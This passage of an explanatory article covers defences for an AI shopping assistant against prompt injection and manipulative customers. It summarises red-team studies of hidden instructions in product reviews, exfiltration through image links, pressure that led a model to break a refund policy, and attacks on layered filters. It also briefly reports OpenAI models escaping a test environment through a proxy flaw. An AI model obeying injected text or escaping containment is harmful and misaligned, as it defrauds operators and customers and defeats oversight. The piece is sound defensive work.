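Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. This is worse for the operator than any fingerprinting result because the attacker no longer has to persuade a model. The kernel still stopped 73% of the attacks.

The restrictions may have made the agent less useful. Without an attack, the restricted agent completed 58% of its tasks, compared with 68% for the unrestricted one, but with only 37 tasks the difference could be chance. Alhindi took the permissions from AgentDojo's own solution to each task. A real operator has to grant permissions before knowing what the user will ask, and would probably grant more. All the tests used one older model, GPT-4o mini.

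A lighter version has a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts work. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), this reduced the attack success rate to 6.5% with no measurable loss of usefulness. A prompt-injection classifier reduced it to 7.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 67.1% without a defence to 42.1%.

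Restricting an agent's tools works badly when one tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) tested two privilege controls, adapted for agents that run shell commands, and found no measurable security gain. A shell can read files, delete them and send data, so an agent with permission to use it can already do most of what an attacker would want.

The shop's assistant needs its refund tool, so removing all its other tools would not protect the refunds. In Alhindi's tests, every successful attack used only tools the task required, and about half of these attacks used the payment tool to send money to the attacker.

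### Limiting each refund

The shop therefore has to restrict what the refund tool will accept. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a retail policy that allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. When this rule appeared only in the system prompt, even Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke it after a simulated customer complained persistently. When separate software checked the refund, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

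Customers can apply this kind of pressure without knowing which model they are talking to. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a retail assistant a written policy and had simulated customers try to talk it into breaking the rules. The customers couldn't see the policy or the tools, but they changed their stories in response to the assistant's answers. Across six models, the assistants failed in 39% of these conversations on average. This figure overstates the harm because it includes cases where the assistant resisted the attack but then failed to complete a legitimate request.

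Two defences lowered the failure rate only modestly, to 31% with fixed checks on proposed actions and to 30% with a second model that read the whole conversation. Without these defences, the failure rate rose to 56% when the customer first made an unrelated, honest request. Opening with a genuine question about delivery may therefore make a conversation more dangerous than opening with a demand for money.

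Fixed checks can do better if they cover the right rules. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a program that turns a written policy into checks on each tool call. On a retail customer-service benchmark, these checks cut the share of changes to customers' orders and accounts that broke the policy from 30.8% to 6.9%, with no significant loss in completed tasks. Just over half of the remaining violations were of two rules that the program had failed to translate, including the one on where refunds may go. The shop would do well to write that rule by hand and test it.

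Automatic translation can also produce rules that make an agent useless. One draft rule required customers to identify themselves before the agent could do anything, including look up their identity, so no conversation could proceed. Yu and colleagues added automatic checks to find such rules before deployment.

In AgentDojo's banking tests, a set of fixed rules reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, while ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. The rules allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before, so they also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. Progent, a system that writes new restrictions for each request, reduced successful attacks to 5.6% and completed tasks to 62.5%. It had trouble with requests such as paying a bill "like last month", because the user hadn't named a recipient and the restrictions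 couldn't specify one.

The shop's refund service can get almost everything it needs from its own records. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a test refund agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, confirm that it is eligible and refund exactly the authorised amount. The shop can have ordinary software carry out these steps, so the model supplies only the order number and the customer's reason. The table compares this design with an assistant that can refund anything to anyone.

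| | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the assistant can read | Every customer's | The logged-in customer's |
| Amount of a refund | Whatever the model enters | The price on the order, once only |
| Destination | Any card or account | The card that paid for the order |
| Total without staff approval | No limit | $2,000 a day across the shop |
| Worst outcome | The attacker copies every customer's order history and empties the shop's payment account | The attacker gets refunds for shoes and keeps them |

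If the assistant has broad permissions, a limit on messages wouldn't contain the loss, because the assistant may be able to issue dozens of refunds in response to one message. If its permissions are narrow, an attacker who paid $90 for a pair of shoes can get $90 back. An attacker with ten accounts could get $900 back, but only after spending $900 on shoes. With enough accounts, the attacker would reach the $2,000 cap, and honest customers would then also have to wait for staff to approve their refunds.

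Even an attacker who takes over someone else's account gains little, since the refund goes to the victim's card. If the shop also allowed refunds to gift cards, the attacker could spend a gift card in the stolen account.

The shop's records can't show whether a customer is telling the truth about damaged shoes, so the model can still make a bad decision about these claims. Paying refunds only after the warehouse has scanned the returned box would prevent most of the remaining loss, but honest customers would have to wait for their money.

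### When a person has to approve

Human approval can stop an unusual refund that satisfies every automatic rule. The approver has to be a member of staff, because a dishonest customer would confirm a fraudulent refund. Asking the customer to confirm still helps prevent mistakes and catch actions the customer never requested.

Knowing the model doesn't directly help an attacker fool a person, but human approval can still fail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful reviewer could miss data hidden in invisible characters. The shop should show its staff the original order and payment records, because a summary written by the assistant could contain whatever the attacker wanted the reviewer to believe.

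An attacker can also send requests until a reviewer approves one by mistake. If reviewers wrongly approve 2% of bad refunds and the decisions are independent, 50 attempts give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.98^{50}$). A limit of two attempts reduces that to about 4%. In a simulation from *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, 2026), human review without automatic controls failed against repeated requests unless each session had a fixed approval budget.

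In the same simulation, asking for review of actions that depended on untrusted data reduced the harm remaining after automatic checks by 62%. That figure depends on the simulation's assumptions about attackers and reviewers, so the shop shouldn't expect the same reduction.

Approval doesn't have to take much work. In *LivePI* (2026), researchers wrote seven policies for the sensitive actions in their test environment. No attack in their test suites succeeded, and in a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, the system sent only 0.89% of tool calls for review. The share could be higher for the shop, whose assistant routinely handles refunds. If it handles 200 a day and each review takes three minutes, reviewing them all would take ten hours a day, while reviewing only the largest 5% would take half an hour.

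### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

An attacker could use indirect prompt injection against the shop's assistant by hiding an instruction in a product review. When a customer asks about the product, the assistant reads the review and may carry out the instruction using that customer's permissions.

One defence marks such text as data. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, this reduced unsafe actions from 82.5% to 18.3%. But in the comparison of defences that included the tool filter, 40.2% of attacks succeeded despite the marking. The defence depends on the model treating marked text as data, so an attacker who has identified the model can practise on it until an attack works.

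Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. An operator can do this by having one agent read and another act. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested 649 attacks that had worked on a single email agent. When one agent read the messages and only the other could send email, two attacks succeeded. When the sending agent received only a few structured fields, none did.

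Dividing the work among agents can fail if they pass along everything they read. Alhindi built a simulated accounts team in which the agent that read emails had no access to the bank. He sent it an invoice with a note asking to change the supplier's bank account. The agents passed the note to a coordinator, which changed the account in 7 of 40 runs. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted only the supplier, the total and two reference numbers. The account never changed in another 40 runs, because no model received the note.

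Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, tracks untrusted data automatically. It stores the data in variables that the main model can pass to a tool without reading, and it blocks important actions if untrusted text could have influenced them. In the AgentDojo tests, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on.

FIDES reduced the share of banking tasks that an agent using GPT-4o completed from 98.8% to 52.5%. Many of those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies forbid. On workplace tasks such as email and scheduling, the drop was smaller, from 75.0% to 59.0%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the system more effectively, so some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes rather than from the restrictions.

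FIDES assumes that the user is honest, but the shop can't assume this about its customers. Separating untrusted text protects customers from attacks placed in reviews, but it can't protect the shop when a customer types an attack into the chat.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting the model choose only from a fixed list of safe actions, such as showing a customer's latest order. Even an attacker who controls the model completely can then only choose actions from that list. But honest customers whose requests the developers didn't anticipate would have to contact a person.

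### Limits on outbound connections

An attacker who has hijacked the assistant may use it to send out private data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe attacks that put the data into the web address of a link or image. When the customer's browser loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server. The shop can prevent this by blocking external links and images in its chat window. It can also allow the assistant's server to connect only to the order system, the payment company and the model provider.

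Similar limits protect model servers. The campaign that tried to make GreyNoise's decoys connect to outside machines relied partly on Ollama's model download function. GreyNoise recommends blocking such connections and accepting models only from trusted sources.

A firewall can't check whether a permitted connection carries the right data. If the assistant is allowed to send email, it could send one customer's address to another customer. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which data can leave only if every recipient has permission to read it. The software that enforces a limit can also have flaws. Alhindi cites an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the only proxy that connected it to the outside.

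These limits have no effect on an attacker who is chatting with the assistant, because the attacker can read stolen data in its replies. The database has to prevent this by never returning another customer's orders to the assistant.

### How much each extra layer adds

Suppose three filters each stop 90% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated. The share that gets past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

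or 0.1%. Now suppose that one trick defeats all three, and that 5% of attacks use it. At least 5% will get through, however good the filters are against everything else. If each filter still misses 10% of attacks in total, and its other misses are unrelated to those of the other two, the full calculation is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^3 \approx 5.01\%$$

This is about 50 times the rate for independent filters. A fourth filter with the same weakness would still let about 5% of attacks through, but a different kind of control that independently stopped 90% of the remaining attacks would reduce that to 0.5%.

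Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect on 560 dangerous actions that an agent might propose. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Yang also paired a judge with a set of fixed text rules. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

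On their own, the rules performed slightly worse than the second judge, but adding them to the first judge helped much more than adding the second judge did. Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the whole system. An extra set of rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate but caught nothing that the existing rules and three judges had all missed.

None of these tests involved an attacker trying to beat the combination. The rules missed more than half of one collection of actions they were not written for, and someone who knew the rules could write actions that avoided them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested attacks aimed at a complete system of six jailbreak defences. These attacks succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with the 47.3% that the researchers predicted from attacking each defence separately. With a seventh defence added, the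 system refused 83% of harmless requests, so adding filters can also drive away customers.

Filters may fail together because some attacks are hard for any filter to recognise, or because the models behind them have learned similar things. The jailbreak study attributed most of the overlap to difficulty, while Yang couldn't reliably separate the two causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation. In one set of benchmark results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agreement was higher when the models shared a developer or basic design, and when they were more accurate. Buying two excellent filters from different companies may therefore add less protection than the shop expects.

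The shop should be especially careful about using the same model for both its assistant and its filter. An attacker who identified that model could practise against both at once, and a single message might get the assistant to request a fraudulent refund and the filter to approve it. Even then, a refund service that pays only the original card would not send the money to another card.
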